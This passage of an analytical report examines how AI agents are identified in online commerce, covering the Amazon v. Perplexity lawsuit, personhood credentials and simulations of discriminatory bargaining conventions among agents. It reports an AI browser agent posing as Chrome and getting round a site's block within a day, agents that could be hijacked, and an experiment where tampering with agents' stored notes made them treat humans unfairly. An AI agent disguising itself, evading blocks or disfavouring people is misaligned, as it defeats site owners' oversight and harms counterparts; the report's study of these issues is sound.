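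Agents that don't declare themselves are harder to deal with. Some agents run in the cloud and sign their requests, but others operate the user's browser or phone. Educated Guesswork, a blog on internet technology, explains that a browser agent uses the same links, buttons and forms as the user, so it works on a site whether or not the owner wants it there. The site may receive the same cookies and account details as it would from the person. Loosemore therefore advises services to treat a valid login as evidence that someone controls the account, not as proof that a human clicked.

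For such an agent, the service has no deployer's signature to check and no permission to read. It can rely only on its own limits, which apply to every order regardless of who sends it. A rule that refuses agents without a signature would therefore block an agent that openly declares itself but lacks one, while letting in an agent that looks like an ordinary customer.

### Amazon v. Perplexity

A lawsuit in California shows why a company might choose the second route. Perplexity, an AI search company, makes a web browser called Comet, whose assistant can log in to a user's Amazon account, compare products and place orders. Amazon's terms of use require AI agents to identify themselves. Before Comet's release, Amazon had also told Perplexity that it would not authorise the company's AI products in its shop. Ropes & Gray, a law firm, reports that Perplexity declined to use a distinctive *user-agent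 string*, the short text that identifies a browser to a website. Such a string would have allowed Amazon to recognise the assistant and block it.

*Demand to Cease and Desist* (Kaba, 2025), a letter from Amazon's lawyer, says Amazon first noticed Comet's agent in August 2025, when Comet was presenting itself as Google Chrome. According to the letter, Perplexity refused Amazon's request to identify the agent, Amazon then blocked it, and Perplexity released a version that got around the block within 24 hours. The AI Agent Index, a survey of agent products hosted at MIT, gives some independent support for the claim about disguise. It found no documented way in which Comet identifies itself to websites, and it cites third-party accounts that Comet uses the same user-agent string as Chrome.

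Kaba argued that if agents declared themselves, Amazon could watch what they do, restrict conduct that harms customers, and manage security risks. The letter cites press reports that attackers could hijack Comet or trick it into visiting fraudulent sites. Kaba also complained that Comet might not choose the best price or delivery method, and that it didn't let customers add an item to a delivery already on its way.

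Perplexity answered that Amazon was trying to suppress a competing product. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) summarises Perplexity's argument that the agent undermines Amazon's advertising and upselling. For example, an agent that goes straight to a cheap kettle doesn't look at sponsored ones. Perplexity also told the appeals court that its agent acts no differently from a person visiting the shop in a web browser, according to Law360's *Court Stays Perplexity AI Agent Injunction After 9th Circuit Order* (2026).

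Amazon sued in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main federal law against hacking, and a similar Californian law. On 9 March 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney granted a preliminary injunction, an order that applies while a case continues. She found that Amazon was likely to win because it had not authorised the access, even if its customers had. The order never took effect because the courts put it on hold during the appeal, according to Mondaq's *Who’s Really At The Keyboard?* (2026).

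The Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit vacated the injunction on 4 August 2026. Its decision depended on how Comet works. Comet's assistant takes screenshots on the user's computer and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions on where to click. Only the user's browser communicates with Amazon. The hacking law punishes "whoever" accesses a computer without authorisation, and the judges read "whoever" to mean a person. They treated the assistant as a tool and concluded that the user, not Perplexity, had accessed Amazon's computers.

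The judges also worried that Amazon's reading could make ordinary people criminals for using an AI browser. They found Amazon's evidence of harm weak and abstract and its security concerns unconvincing, according to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA*. Judge Milan Smith wrote in the opinion that an injunction "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology", as quoted in MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

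In this ruling, the judges assessed only how likely Amazon was to win under two anti-hacking laws, on the evidence so far. They did not decide whether an agent has to identify itself, or whether Perplexity might owe Amazon something under contract or tort law. The result could differ for an agent that has more autonomy or whose own servers communicate with the shop. *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026) quotes the judges as saying, "We do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI." A footnote in the opinion leaves Amazon free to regulate access through the terms its customers accept.

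In comments published with McCarthy's article, the law professor Eric Goldman asks whether Amazon could now bring claims against Perplexity's users, since the judges' footnote named them as the people who accessed the site. If so, the disguise Perplexity designed for its agent would have protected the company but left the users who instructed the agent open to legal claims.

On 18 August, Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to rehear the case, FindLaw reports, but on 10 September the court left the ruling in place. Amazon filed an amended complaint on 21 September that relied more on contract law. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amazon also accused Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that its own servers contradicted. In the latest ruling, on 1 December 2026, a federal judge cut part of the amended suit but let Amazon's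 claims about the assistant on iPhones and iPads proceed, according to *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid* (Eslinger, 2026). No court has reached a final judgment on any of the claims.

In September, Amazon blocked a second agent, Meta's AI assistant Muse, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from the places where Muse can shop. According to Constantin, Amazon complained, among other things, that Muse doesn't identify itself while browsing and appears to capture customers' login details. Meta had written in its launch announcement that Muse can't see passwords or payment methods. An Amazon spokesperson argued that such applications should operate openly and respect a business's decision about whether to take part.

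### The incentive to hide

Amazon wants agents to identify themselves, and it wants them to leave when it asks. Each request seems reasonable on its own terms, but together they give a deployer a strong reason not to declare its agent. A rough model makes the incentive easier to see. Let v be the value to the deployer of getting its agent into a shop and a the chance that the shop admits an agent that declares itself. Let d be the chance that the shop detects and stops an undeclared agent, and let D be what the deployer then loses, for example in a lawsuit. Declaring pays better than hiding only if

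av > (1 − d)v − dD.

Suppose access is worth 100, the shop stops one undeclared agent in five, and being stopped means a loss of 50. Hiding is then worth 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 50 = 70, so declaring is the better choice only if the chance of admission is above 70%. Perplexity had good reason to think its chance was near zero, since Amazon had already refused. By Amazon's own account, the block that followed detection lasted less than a day, which made hiding even more attractive. The August ruling reduced the legal risk of hiding under the hacking laws, though the contract claims may raise the legal risk again. The model leaves out the deployer's reputation and the chance that customers prefer agents that declare themselves, both of which favour declaring.

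Stronger detection would make hiding less attractive, but an agent that works through the customer's own browser is difficult to detect. A shop can also make declaring more attractive, for example by publishing its conditions and admitting every declared agent that meets them. If it uses declarations mainly to exclude agents, fewer agents will declare themselves, and the shop will lose the deployer's signature and the permission, which are the evidence it would want after a disputed order.

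Not all of Amazon's reasons amount to discrimination. Getting around a block is individual conduct, at least at the level of the company, and a shop may fairly hold it against Perplexity. If Amazon excludes agents because AI browsers are easy to hijack, it is judging them as a statistical category and needs evidence of how often hijacking happens. Excluding agents because they skip advertisements protects Amazon's revenue and has little to do with whether an agent is safe to deal with.

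In each case, a platform owner made the decision. Amazon can ban Comet whatever other shops do, and it can lift the ban at any time. No single company could end a convention among agents in that way. The lawsuit is therefore evidence about the disadvantages of being recognised, but not about whether bargaining agents would form such conventions by themselves.

The dispute is also about access, not price. Neither the Comet case nor the Muse case offers a well-documented example of a seller charging declared agents more or giving them worse terms, and United's plan to block unauthorised agents also concerns access. The tag-swapping test would work here too, with the same order sent once from a declared agent and once from an ordinary browser session. The test would be harder to run at shops that already vary prices between customers, since it would need many pairs of orders to separate the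 effect of the declaration from the usual variation.

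## What do personhood credentials prove, and whom do they separate?

A shop that can't spot an agent inside a customer's browser could instead ask customers to prove that they are human. *Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) describes how they could do this with a *personhood credential*, a digital credential that proves its holder is a real and distinct person without revealing who they are. "Person" here means a human being, so a company can't hold such a credential.

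Personhood credentials rely on AI systems being unable to turn up at an office or break modern cryptography, however well they imitate humans on a screen. A person passes one check that depends on the physical world, then uses cryptography to prove to websites that they passed. CAPTCHA puzzles, by contrast, test only on-screen behavior, and AI systems can now solve them.

### One person, one credential, many pseudonyms

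Suppose the hinge manufacturer goes back to using a human sales representative, and an online marketplace wants to give each person a single account. Adler and colleagues leave the exact construction open, but the one they sketch would work roughly like this:

1. *The representative enrols.* She shows an *issuer*, an organisation that hands out credentials, that she is a person and hasn't enrolled with it before. She might use her passport or an iris scan, or people who already hold credentials might vouch for her. If she uses her passport, the issuer records that somebody has enrolled with it.
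2. *The issuer lists her key.* Her phone creates a secret key sk and a matching public key pk. The issuer adds pk to its list L of valid credentials. It never sees sk, and it doesn't have to record which passport goes with which key.
3. *She proves that she is on the list.* To open an account at marketplace m, her phone computes a pseudonym n = F(sk, m), where F is a function that nobody can run backwards to find sk. The phone also sends a *zero-knowledge proof*, which convinces the marketplace that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. Here the statement is "I know a secret key whose public key is on L, and n comes from that key and this marketplace."
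4. *The marketplace looks for n in its records.* If n is there, she already has an account. If not, the marketplace opens one.

At a trade forum f, her pseudonym would be F(sk, f), which looks unrelated to the first. The marketplace and the forum can't link the two pseudonyms, even if they compare records with the issuer. But the marketplace can recognise her when she returns, so if it suspends her for fraud, she can't simply open another account with the same credential.

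Each issuer gives a person only one credential, so someone could open three accounts on a marketplace that accepts three issuers. Adler and colleagues deliberately accept this because a single issuer would have too much power over the people who depend on it. A handful of issuers gives people some choice while still preventing a fraudster from creating enough accounts to pose as a crowd.

The credential also doesn't stop websites from tracking the representative through her browser or network address. If the issuer keeps no link between her passport and her key, it can't tell which key to cancel when she loses her phone. An issuer can solve this by storing more about her or by letting credentials expire quickly, so that a lost one soon stops working.

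### Who is at the keyboard?

After these steps, the marketplace knows that someone the issuer accepted as a person has opened one account. It doesn't know whether she works for the hinge manufacturer, is allowed to promise a delivery date, or keeps her promises.

A personhood credential doesn't prove who is using an account after it has been opened. The person who opened it can give the login to an AI agent. Adler and colleagues acknowledge this, with the example of someone who hands a verified dating profile to an AI agent to run a scam. A website that forbids this would have to look for signs such as an account that is active at all hours. Adler and colleagues also predict "authentication farms", where people verify accounts and pass them to AI systems, if a service sets no limit on how many accounts each credential can open.

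Porcelli (2026), in *Clear Human Web*, reaches the same conclusion about a related scheme, which would build on the digital identity wallets that EU member states must offer by December 2026. A person's browser would give each website an anonymous token showing that some person vouches for the visiting software. In Porcelli's analysis, the website couldn't tell a person reading a page from a program reading it with her permission, or from a stranger who had rented her tokens.

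Porcelli notes that some users of Idena, an earlier system that verified humans with tests they all took at the same time, rented out their keys. His scheme would limit the damage from renting by giving each person a fixed number of tokens per period. But current wallets can't enforce that limit, because one user can create several pseudonyms with the same issuer.

### People who can't get a credential, and the issuers who decide

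Around 850 million people have no official identity document, according to figures cited by Adler and colleagues. If issuers rely on such documents, these people can't enrol, and refugees may struggle to get or keep a credential. Frequent checks would also be hard on people who are less comfortable with technology, including many older adults. A hostile government could deny credentials to dissidents, whose posts might then look like bot posts. Issuers could create fake credentials for their own use, and large websites could choose which issuers to accept for commercial reasons.

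Their remedies include several competing issuers, audits, and backup procedures for people who lose access. They would also prefer websites to make the credential optional for basic services. They think it could help excluded people too, since about 3.3 billion people lack an official digital identity for online transactions and a personhood credential might be easier to get. That is plausible only if the issuer asks for less than existing schemes do, and an issuer that requires a passport would not.

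Biometric credentials don't require documents, but *AI and the Future of Digital Public Squares* (2024) points out that not everyone has an iris to scan. A person also can't replace an iris, so a mistake in the records could exclude them permanently. If they need the credential to use a service and have no alternative, their consent to the scan means little.

A holder can also lose access later. In Porcelli's scheme, if a government revokes someone's identity data, that person can't get new tokens after the current period ends. Other holders will fail a check because of an old phone or a bad connection. *ShadowPath* (2026), a proposal for checking privately whether a credential is still valid, therefore says in its ethics statement that nobody should treat a failed or delayed proof as misconduct in itself.

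Some people will not want a personhood credential. Ide and Sharma (2025), in *Personhood Credentials*, interviewed 23 people and found them sceptical, partly because they couldn't judge the risks of a new technology. Their preferences depended on what data they would have to provide and on whether a government or a company would issue the credential. Twenty-three interviews can't show how common such doubts are, but World's experience also suggests that some people are reluctant. World, which OpenAI's Sam Altman co-founded, verifies people by scanning their irises. Axios' *Sam Altman's "proof of human" company pushes into mainstream services* (2026) reports that World has new integrations with services including Zoom, Tinder and Shopify but has struggled to get everyday internet users to sign up. By its own count, World has verified about 18 million people. Some of Adler's co-authors also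 worked at OpenAI. They disclose the connection between OpenAI and World and endorse no particular system.

### Agents with a human behind them

Adler and colleagues also suggest that people could use their credentials to vouch for AI agents. They worry about agents that admit to being AI but claim to work for someone who doesn't exist. On TradeHub, their hypothetical marketplace, agents negotiate for users, and each user can filter out agents that no verified person has vouched for. If an agent cheats and its user does nothing, TradeHub can suspend that user's right to vouch for agents.

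This could also expose several agents that secretly work for one person. A hinge buyer might send five agents to make very low offers so that the seller believes hinges are worth less than they are. If all five had to use the same credential, the marketplace would see the same pseudonym five times. But a seller who lost money couldn't sue with only the pseudonym because, as Adler and colleagues recognise, legal claims need an identifiable principal, which the credential alone doesn't provide.

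Companies now sell versions of this idea. The Defiant's *World Launches AgentKit to Let AI Agents Carry Proof of Human Backing* reports that World's AgentKit lets a verified human delegate their World ID to an agent, which the company then calls a "human-backed agent". With VeryAI, a competitor, the user scans a code for the agent, reviews what it may do and confirms with a palm scan, according to Biometric Update's *VeryAI leverages palm biometrics to bind AI agents to users*. Platforms can then check whether a verified human owns the agent, which the company claims takes less than two seconds.

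VeryAI also asks the user for another palm scan when the agent attempts something sensitive, such as a payment. The new scan is better evidence of a person's approval than a credential lent months earlier, but it doesn't show who conducted the negotiation that led to the payment.

These products let counterparts sort each other into verified people, agents with a verified person behind them, and everyone else, but these groups don't match the facts very well.

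| Who is acting | Credential shown | How the counterpart would classify them |
|---|---|---|
| A person | Their own | Verified person |
| An agent that declares itself | Its principal's | Human-backed agent |
| An agent that poses as a person | Borrowed or rented | Verified person |
| An agent | None | No verified person |
| A person | None | No verified person |

Even if vouching is voluntary, Adler and colleagues expect suspicion to fall on agents without it. They refer to a result in economics. If honest parties can easily prove their honesty, they will do so, and everyone else can conclude that those who remain silent have something to hide. The conclusion is sound only if nearly all honest parties can get the proof, and many could not:

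- *Agents of people without credentials.* These include refugees, dissidents, people who refuse an iris scan, and someone who lost her phone last week.
- *Agents on unsupported software.* Unchained's *world expands agentkit as it bids to verify the humans behind ai* reports that AgentKit needs a verified World ID, the World App and a supported agent, such as Claude Code or Codex.
- *Agents of organisations.* The hinge manufacturer isn't a human being. An employee could vouch for its agent, but then a suspension for the company's conduct would fall on her, and the agent would lose its backing if she left.
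- *Useful programs with no single user.* Search engines and web archives send out programs that nobody would want to lock out. Porcelli would let them identify their operator by a signature, with each website free to refuse them.

A missing credential may well predict fraud on some marketplaces, but if a refugee has no credential, a seller that relies on this pattern will charge their agent more because of what fraudsters' agents did.

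### How agents treat counterparts described as human

In experiments by Dvorak and colleagues (2024), summarised in *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty* (2025), people in two-player games became less prosocial once they learned that the other player was GPT. Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026) studied how agents treat people in *When Agents See Humans as the Outgroup*.

The experiment used 64 agents, all running on GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. Each agent played a school student who belonged to a group and had to divide points between two other students by choosing one of 13 columns in a table. In one version of the table, column 1 gave 18 points to the first student and 6 to the second, column 7 gave both 12, and column 13 gave them 7 and 18. In two other versions, favouring the first student took either more or fewer points from the second than the first gained. The agent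 received none of the points, and its only information about the two students was which group each belonged to.

When both students belonged to the same group, the agents chose columns close to 7 on average. In the important case, the agent chose between a student from its own group, who was always listed first, and a student from the other group. Wang and colleagues ran this case with another group of agents, then with a group described as entirely human.

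When the other group consisted of agents, the allocators clearly favoured their own group in all three versions of the table. In one version, an allocator chose column 1, which gave its own group's student 19 points and the other student −14, and explained that it wanted to support its own group. When the other group was described as human, the favouritism disappeared in all three versions, so the agents did not disfavour humans by default.

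Wang and colleagues then weakened the agents' belief that real humans were present. The task still described the other group as human, but the experimenters tampered with the agents' stored profiles, the notes they kept between decisions, or both, to cast doubt on this. Favouritism returned in every version. The table gives the results for the version described above, with the average choice converted into approximate points.

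| Other group | Average column | Points to own group | Points to other group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents | 4.17 | 14.8 | 9.2 |
| Described as human | 6.72 | 12.3 | 11.7 |
| Described as human, profile altered | 6.38 | 12.6 | 11.4 |
| Described as human, notes altered | 3.05 | 16.0 | 8.0 |
| Described as human, both altered | 2.88 | 16.1 | 7.9 |
| Both altered, with a defence | 6.96 | 12.0 | 12.0 |

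Altering the profile had a small effect that faded over repeated decisions, while altering the notes had a large, lasting effect and left the supposed humans slightly worse off than the other group of agents had been. The agents still chose columns near 7 when both students came from the same group, so the doubt hadn't just made them careless about fairness.

The defence was a filter on what the agents could store. It replaced unverifiable claims about who was human with a note that the agent couldn't check this and would follow the labels in the task. With the filter on, the favouritism was no longer statistically detectable.

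Wang and colleagues conclude that the model has learned a norm of fairness towards humans that it applies only when it believes a human is present. The results fit that explanation, but they come from 64 copies of one small model playing schoolchildren, and no humans took part. Wang and colleagues say they don't know how far the bias carries over to real deployments. A newer model with money at stake could be more or less biased.

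### Would a verified human tag protect people?

If agents hold back when they believe a person is present, people have an interest in being believed to be human. Today the sales representative can type "I'm human", but so can any agent to get gentler treatment, and after enough false claims a buyer's agent would have reason to ignore them all. A personhood credential would make the claim much harder to fake. It would also help against the kind of tampering that Wang's team studied, if the agent's software checks the credential each time and doesn't rely on stored notes.

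The same credential would help an agent exploit people. Human negotiators get tired, can't compare a thousand prices in a minute, and may accept a poor offer to finish on time. A buyer's agent told to get the lowest price could use the credential to identify human sellers and stall them, and it would make fewer mistakes if the credential were more reliable. The credential might do harm even if no agent were trying to exploit people, since the agents in Del Giudice's experiments split into factions over labels that carried no information.

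The protective argument seems stronger for people who carry the tag, since the agents tested by Wang and colleagues treated counterparts described as human fairly until someone tampered with the agents. The agents had no proof that a counterpart was human, and the word "human" was enough. The experiment therefore supports telling agents that a person is present, but it provides little evidence about what verification would add. If agents with rented credentials received the same fair treatment, the verified tag might lose its effect too.

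People without a credential could end up worse off than before. Suppose 100 counterparts all say they are human, and 60 of them are. Without credentials, a buyer's agent should put the chance that any one of them is human at 60%. If 50 of the 60 people then get credentials and show them, the other 50 counterparts are 10 people and 40 agents, so the chance for each drops to 20%. If the agent's restraint depends on how likely it thinks a counterpart is to be human, those 10 people lose protection because others have proved their humanity. Many of them will be refugees who couldn't enrol or people who refused to.

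Deployers could avoid this by having their agents treat every counterpart as possibly human, whatever credential it shows. The filter in the experiment was similar in that it restored fair treatment without proving that anyone was human. But agents posing as people would get the same restraint, which a deployer whose agent bargains for money may not want.

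## How can a tag with no meaning produce an unequal bargain?

Wang's agents favoured their own group although they gained nothing by it. Unequal treatment can also arise among agents that have no preference between groups and only try to get a good deal. Axtell, Epstein and Young (2000) simulated this in *The Emergence of Classes in a Multi-Agent Bargaining Model*. They had human societies in mind, with tags such as eye colour, but their simulated agents use a rule simple enough for any purchasing software to follow.

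### A game with three demands

Suppose the hinge manufacturer would sell for as little as $1.00 a hinge and the furniture maker would pay up to $1.50. A deal for 20,000 hinges is then worth $10,000 to the two companies together, and the price determines how they split it. Each agent demands 30%, 50% or 70% of this gain without knowing the other's demand. If the demands add up to 100% or less, each agent gets what it demanded. Otherwise, there is no deal and both get nothing. If both agents demand 50%, the price is $1.25. If the seller's agent demands 70% and the buyer's agent 30%, the price is $1.35.

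An outcome is stable if neither agent could do better by changing only its own demand. The three stable outcomes are 50/50, 70/30 and 30/70. Each uses up the whole gain, and the rules of the game don't favour any one of them.

In the simulation, agents meet in random pairs and play this game over and over. Each agent remembers the last m demands that it met from each group. When it meets a Qwen agent, it consults only its memory of Qwen agents and assumes that this one will behave as they did. Let p_L, p_M and p_H be the shares of low, medium and high demands in that memory. The agent then expects the following payoffs:

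- Demanding 30 always succeeds, so it is worth 30.
- Demanding 50 succeeds unless the counterpart demands 70, so it is worth 50(p_L + p_M).
- Demanding 70 succeeds only if the counterpart demands 30, so it is worth 70p_L.

The agent makes the demand with the highest expected payoff. With a small probability ε, it instead picks one of the three demands at random, which represents mistakes and experiments.

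### Two memories that keep each other going

In a hypothetical market, some agents run on GPT and others on Qwen, and both groups include buyers and sellers. The table shows what one agent from each group remembers of the other group's last ten demands.

| Agent | Low, medium and high demands remembered | Worth of demanding 30 | Worth of demanding 50 | Worth of demanding 70 | Its demand |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
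| GPT agent | 6, 2, 2 | 30 | 40 | 42 | 70 |
| Qwen agent | 2, 3, 5 | 30 | 25 | 14 | 30 |

When these two meet, the GPT agent demands 70, the Qwen agent demands 30, and the deal goes through. The GPT agent adds another low demand to its memory of Qwen agents, and the Qwen agent adds another high demand to its memory of GPT agents. If the other agents in each group behave like these two and no agent chooses at random, after ten deals the GPT agent remembers only low demands and the Qwen agent only high ones. The Qwen agent can then expect to get 30 if it demands 30 and nothing if it demands more.

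The two agents have the same skill, memory length and rule. If they swapped memories, the Qwen agent would get the 70. But neither can do better by changing only its own demand. A Qwen agent that insists on 50 loses the deal, and a GPT agent that asks for only 50 gets 20 less.

Economists usually explain discrimination either by prejudice or by the use of group membership to guess traits such as a worker's productivity. *Recent Contributions to Theories of Discrimination* (Onuchic, 2023) treats social norms as a separate explanation, because they can sustain unequal treatment without prejudice or any underlying difference between groups. In one model Onuchic describes, agents turn down profitable partnerships with the other group because they expect their own group to shun them afterwards. In Axtell's model, the prospect of losing the deal is enough to keep agents following the norm, without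 any threat of shunning.

Once the convention exists, the tag "Qwen" predicts a demand of 30 almost perfectly, much as the arbitrary labels in Chen's experiment came to predict behaviour. An auditor who checked only whether the tag improves forecasts would therefore conclude that GPT agents have a sound reason to demand 70, even though the pattern exists only because agents base their demands on the tag.

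### Can the convention start from nothing?

Axtell and colleagues ran their simulation with 50 agents of each type, a memory of 20 and ε = 0.2. Each agent took part in one deal per period on average. The runs started from different random memories and led to different outcomes. After 150 periods, one run had come close to equal splits both within and between the groups. Another had equal splits within each group after 225 periods, but a 70/30 split between them. In a third, after 260 periods, members of the disadvantaged group also kept demanding too much or too little of each other.

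These runs show that an unequal convention can form, but not how often. Poza, Villafáñez and colleagues (2011), in *New Insights on the Emergence of Classes Model*, repeated the simulation with 100 agents and a memory of 20, and it never produced discrimination. They contacted Axtell to make sure they had the decision rule right. Unequal conventions appeared only with fewer agents and shorter memories, for example ten agents of each type with a memory of five.

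The convention formed much more often under a new rule, in which each agent prepared only for the most frequent demand in its memory. Suppose an agent remembers four low, three medium and three high demands. Under the original rule, it demands 50, because demanding 50 earns 35 on average and demanding 70 earns 28. Under the new rule, it expects a low demand and asks for 70. An agent that reduces its experience to "Qwen agents usually give in" is using something like the new rule.

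Weisbuch (2018), in *Persistence of discrimination*, raised a more basic doubt. His agents don't remember what others demanded. Each keeps a score J for every demand, based on what that demand has earned it. After a deal, all three scores shrink by a fraction γ, and the agent adds its payoff to the score of the demand it made. It then chooses demand j with probability

P_j = exp(βJ_j) / Σ exp(βJ_k),

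where the sum runs over all three demands and a larger β makes the agent stick more closely to its highest score. In this version, the 70/30 split was stable once it existed, but it never arose from unbiased random starting points. It arose only when one group already leaned towards high demands. Weisbuch therefore argues that learning from experience can reinforce discrimination and make it last, but doesn't create it in an equal society. He points out that wars and invasions often leave behind discrimination that continues long after they end.

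Both models predict that the convention will persist once it forms, but they differ on how it forms. The case for persistence is stronger, because Poza's team rarely saw the convention form. But a market of AI agents may start out biased. Suppose an early Qwen release was poor at bargaining and accepted almost anything. Its counterparts' logs would be full of its low demands, and a better release under the same name would face demands of 70 from its first day. Language models may also have learned expectations about each other in training, but only experiments can settle whether they have.

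### Why it can last without being permanent

In Axtell's model, random choices can eventually undo any convention. A GPT agent that remembers only low demands from Qwen agents will demand 70. But if three of its last ten Qwen counterparts demanded 50 by chance, demanding 70 would yield 49 on average and demanding 50 would yield 50, so the agent switches to 50.

With ε = 0.2, a Qwen agent demands 50 by accident in one of every 15 deals on average. If these accidents are independent, the chance that a GPT agent finds at least three of them in its memory of ten deals is about 2.5%. With a memory of 20 deals, it would need to find at least six, and the chance falls to about 0.15%. With a memory of ten deals and ε halved to 0.1, the chance is about 0.4%.

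The convention doesn't end when one GPT agent demands 50 instead of 70. The Qwen agent it meets remembers one demand of 50 among many of 70 and keeps demanding 30. Demanding 50 becomes better for a Qwen agent than demanding 30 only when fewer than four of its last ten GPT counterparts demanded 70. Many GPT agents would have to demand less than 70 at about the same time, which becomes less likely as the population grows. So larger populations, longer memories and less noise all make the convention last longer.

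Axtell and colleagues measured this kind of persistence only in a population without tags that was stuck in a wasteful mixture of high and low demands. With ten agents and ε = 0.1, the average wait for an equal split was over 100,000 periods at a memory of 13 and about a million at a memory of 18. The wait grew exponentially with both memory length and the number of agents. They couldn't measure how long the 70/30 convention between tagged groups lasts because it almost never ended, even with settings that should have made it easy to escape. Yet they report a mathematical result that equal splits prevail in the very long run if noise is low, memories are long and the population is much larger than the memory length.

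No person could make a million deals. If an AI agent closed 100 deals a day, the run that reached a 70/30 split after 225 periods would have taken just over two days, and a million periods would take 27 years. Companies will replace their models long before then, but a new model that is given the old one's logs will also adopt the convention.

In Weisbuch's version, the convention is even harder to undo because his agents experiment less as one demand builds up a higher score than the others. With his settings of γ = 0.05 and β = 2, an agent that always gets 30 ends up with a score of 6 for that demand and almost zero for the others, so it tries something else about once in 80,000 deals. Axtell's agents, with ε = 0.2, try something other than their best choice about once in eight deals.

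### Why the smaller group often gets less

So far the two groups have been the same size, and chance or history has decided which one gets 70. Bruner (2017), in *Minority (dis)advantage in population games*, found that being in the minority can put a group at a disadvantage. His agents demand 4, 5 or 6 units out of 10, and within each group, demands that earn more than the average become more common. When the groups were equal in size, nearly 60% of simulations ended in equal splits between them, and each group got the larger share in half of the rest. When one group made up 1% of the population, it ended up with the smaller share in about 62% of simulations and the larger share in less than 7%.

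The smaller group gets the worse bargain because it learns how to deal with the other group faster. In a market with 90 GPT agents and 10 Qwen agents that meet at random, about 91 of a Qwen agent's 100 deals are with GPT agents, but only about 10 of a GPT agent's 100 deals are with Qwen agents. So the Qwen agents adapt to the GPT agents long before the GPT agents adapt to them. If the best early response is to play safe and ask for little, the Qwen agents learn to do that first, and the GPT agents gradually learn that they can ask for more.

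O'Connor (2017), in *The Cultural Red King Effect*, found the same pattern with agents that have limited memories, as in Axtell's model. The name refers to a finding in biology that when two species benefit each other, the one that evolves more slowly can end up with the better deal. The direction of the effect depended on the size of the low demand. The table compares O'Connor's results with a simple calculation of what each demand earns at the start, when counterparts make all three demands equally often.

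| Low and high demands | Low earns | Medium earns | High earns | Group that gained from the difference in size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 and 90 | 10 | 33.3 | 30 | Smaller |
| 20 and 80 | 20 | 33.3 | 26.7 | Smaller |
| 30 and 70 | 30 | 33.3 | 23.3 | Larger |
| 40 and 60 | 40 | 33.3 | 20 | Larger |
| 45 and 55 | 45 | 33.3 | 18.3 | Larger |

The advantage switches from one group to the other where the low demand starts to earn more than the high one. Fast learners move towards whichever demand earns more early on, so they get stuck with low demands in the bottom three rows and tend to gain in the top two. But the smaller group's gain was modest because equal splits were the most common outcome when the low demand was 10 or 20.

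Two changes made things worse for the smaller group. The first made agents averse to risk, so that a small certain gain counted for more than a gamble on a large one. The larger group then gained even when the low demand was 20. A furniture maker that would have to stop production without hinges would probably want its agent to bargain like this. For the second change, O'Connor made agents initially suspicious, so that they were more likely to demand the high amount when they had no experience of the other group. With a low demand of 30 and a majority of 90%, the majority's chance of coming out ahead rose from 20% to about 85%.

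Memory can have the same effect as size. O'Connor describes earlier work by Young, one of Axtell's co-authors, in which the group with the shorter memory gets the worse deal because it reacts too readily to the other side's mistakes. A small deployer whose agents start afresh each morning has a shorter memory than a large one that pools the logs of thousands of negotiations, so the small deployer's customers might get worse deals even if its model bargains just as well.

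The result doesn't hold for every game or every way of learning. Bruner also tested a game in which two groups want to meet but prefer different places. A minority of 5% got its favourite place in over 64% of simulations. The minority's disadvantage disappeared when the same fraction of each group updated its behaviour in every round, since neither group then learned faster. Bruner doesn't claim that group size explains most real cases of minority disadvantage.

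### What the convention needs, and what agent IDs supply

A tag can produce an unequal bargain only if agents can read it. When a quarter of Bruner's population belonged to the minority, the minority's extra disadvantage vanished once agents misread tags more than about 5% of the time, and equal splits became overwhelmingly likely. People guessing which model wrote a message might well make that many mistakes. Software that checks a signed agent card would almost never mistake which firm signed it. The signature that protects a buyer from impostors therefore also makes "Harrow Agents" a tag that other agents would almost never misread.

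The tag must also be hard to change. If Qwen agents could freely call themselves GPT agents, they would do so as soon as GPT agents got better deals, and the tag would stop predicting anything. Certified model names would prevent this. The furniture maker could still switch to an agent that really runs on GPT, but if many small customers did the same, the convention would strengthen the market leader.

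Memory has to be organised by tag as well. An agent that starts every session with an empty memory can't learn the convention by itself. But its deployer can learn it from negotiation logs that record each counterpart's provider, and pass it on through instructions or training. The incident databases that Chan and colleagues proposed would also be organised by system, although they would record harm rather than bargaining.

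The groups must deal with each other repeatedly, but the same two agents need not meet twice. A busy marketplace easily meets this condition. But Axtell's agents must bargain with whomever they are paired with, while a furniture maker facing a demand of 70 can ask another manufacturer. A GPT seller willing to accept 50 would win that order, so competition among the sellers who benefit from the convention could break it. This is probably the best reason to doubt that the model would carry over to an open market with many sellers. The objection is weaker where there are only two or three suppliers, or where every supplier uses the same sales agent.

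An ID may contain several tags, such as the provider, the model family and the version. Onuchic observes that economic theory does little to explain which characteristics come to matter. Removing the model family from an ID might therefore just move the convention to the provider.

### When tags help

Without a tag, a population can get stuck with some agents demanding 70 and others 30. If three in seven demand 30, both demands earn 30 on average, so no agent has a reason to switch. Failed deals and unclaimed shares waste 40% of the possible gain. A tag can end this waste. If GPT agents always demand 70 from Qwen agents, who accept 30, the Qwen agents earn as much as before and the GPT agents earn 40 more. Bruner reports that these mixtures disappear when two groups deal only with each other, though they can return if members also deal within their own group.

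That is a real benefit, but an equal split wastes nothing either, gives the Qwen agents 50 and doesn't require a tag. Tags are easier to justify when the parties must do different things. For example, one agent has to draft the contract while the other waits to review it. If each chooses at random, they make the same choice half the time and the deal stalls. A rule that the seller's agent drafts would solve this, using only a fact both agents already know. The same fact could support a bad convention, such as sellers always getting 70, and hiding the model family wouldn't prevent that.

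Sometimes the agents have the same role, as when two purchasing agents share a lorry and one of them has to pay the deposit. The rule "the Qwen agent pays" would settle who pays whenever one ran on Qwen and the other on GPT, but Qwen agents would always be the ones paying. The rule "the agent with the lower session number pays" would work for any pair, and if the numbers are random and new for each deal, each agent would pay about half the time.

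## Do language-model agents form groups around identity tags?

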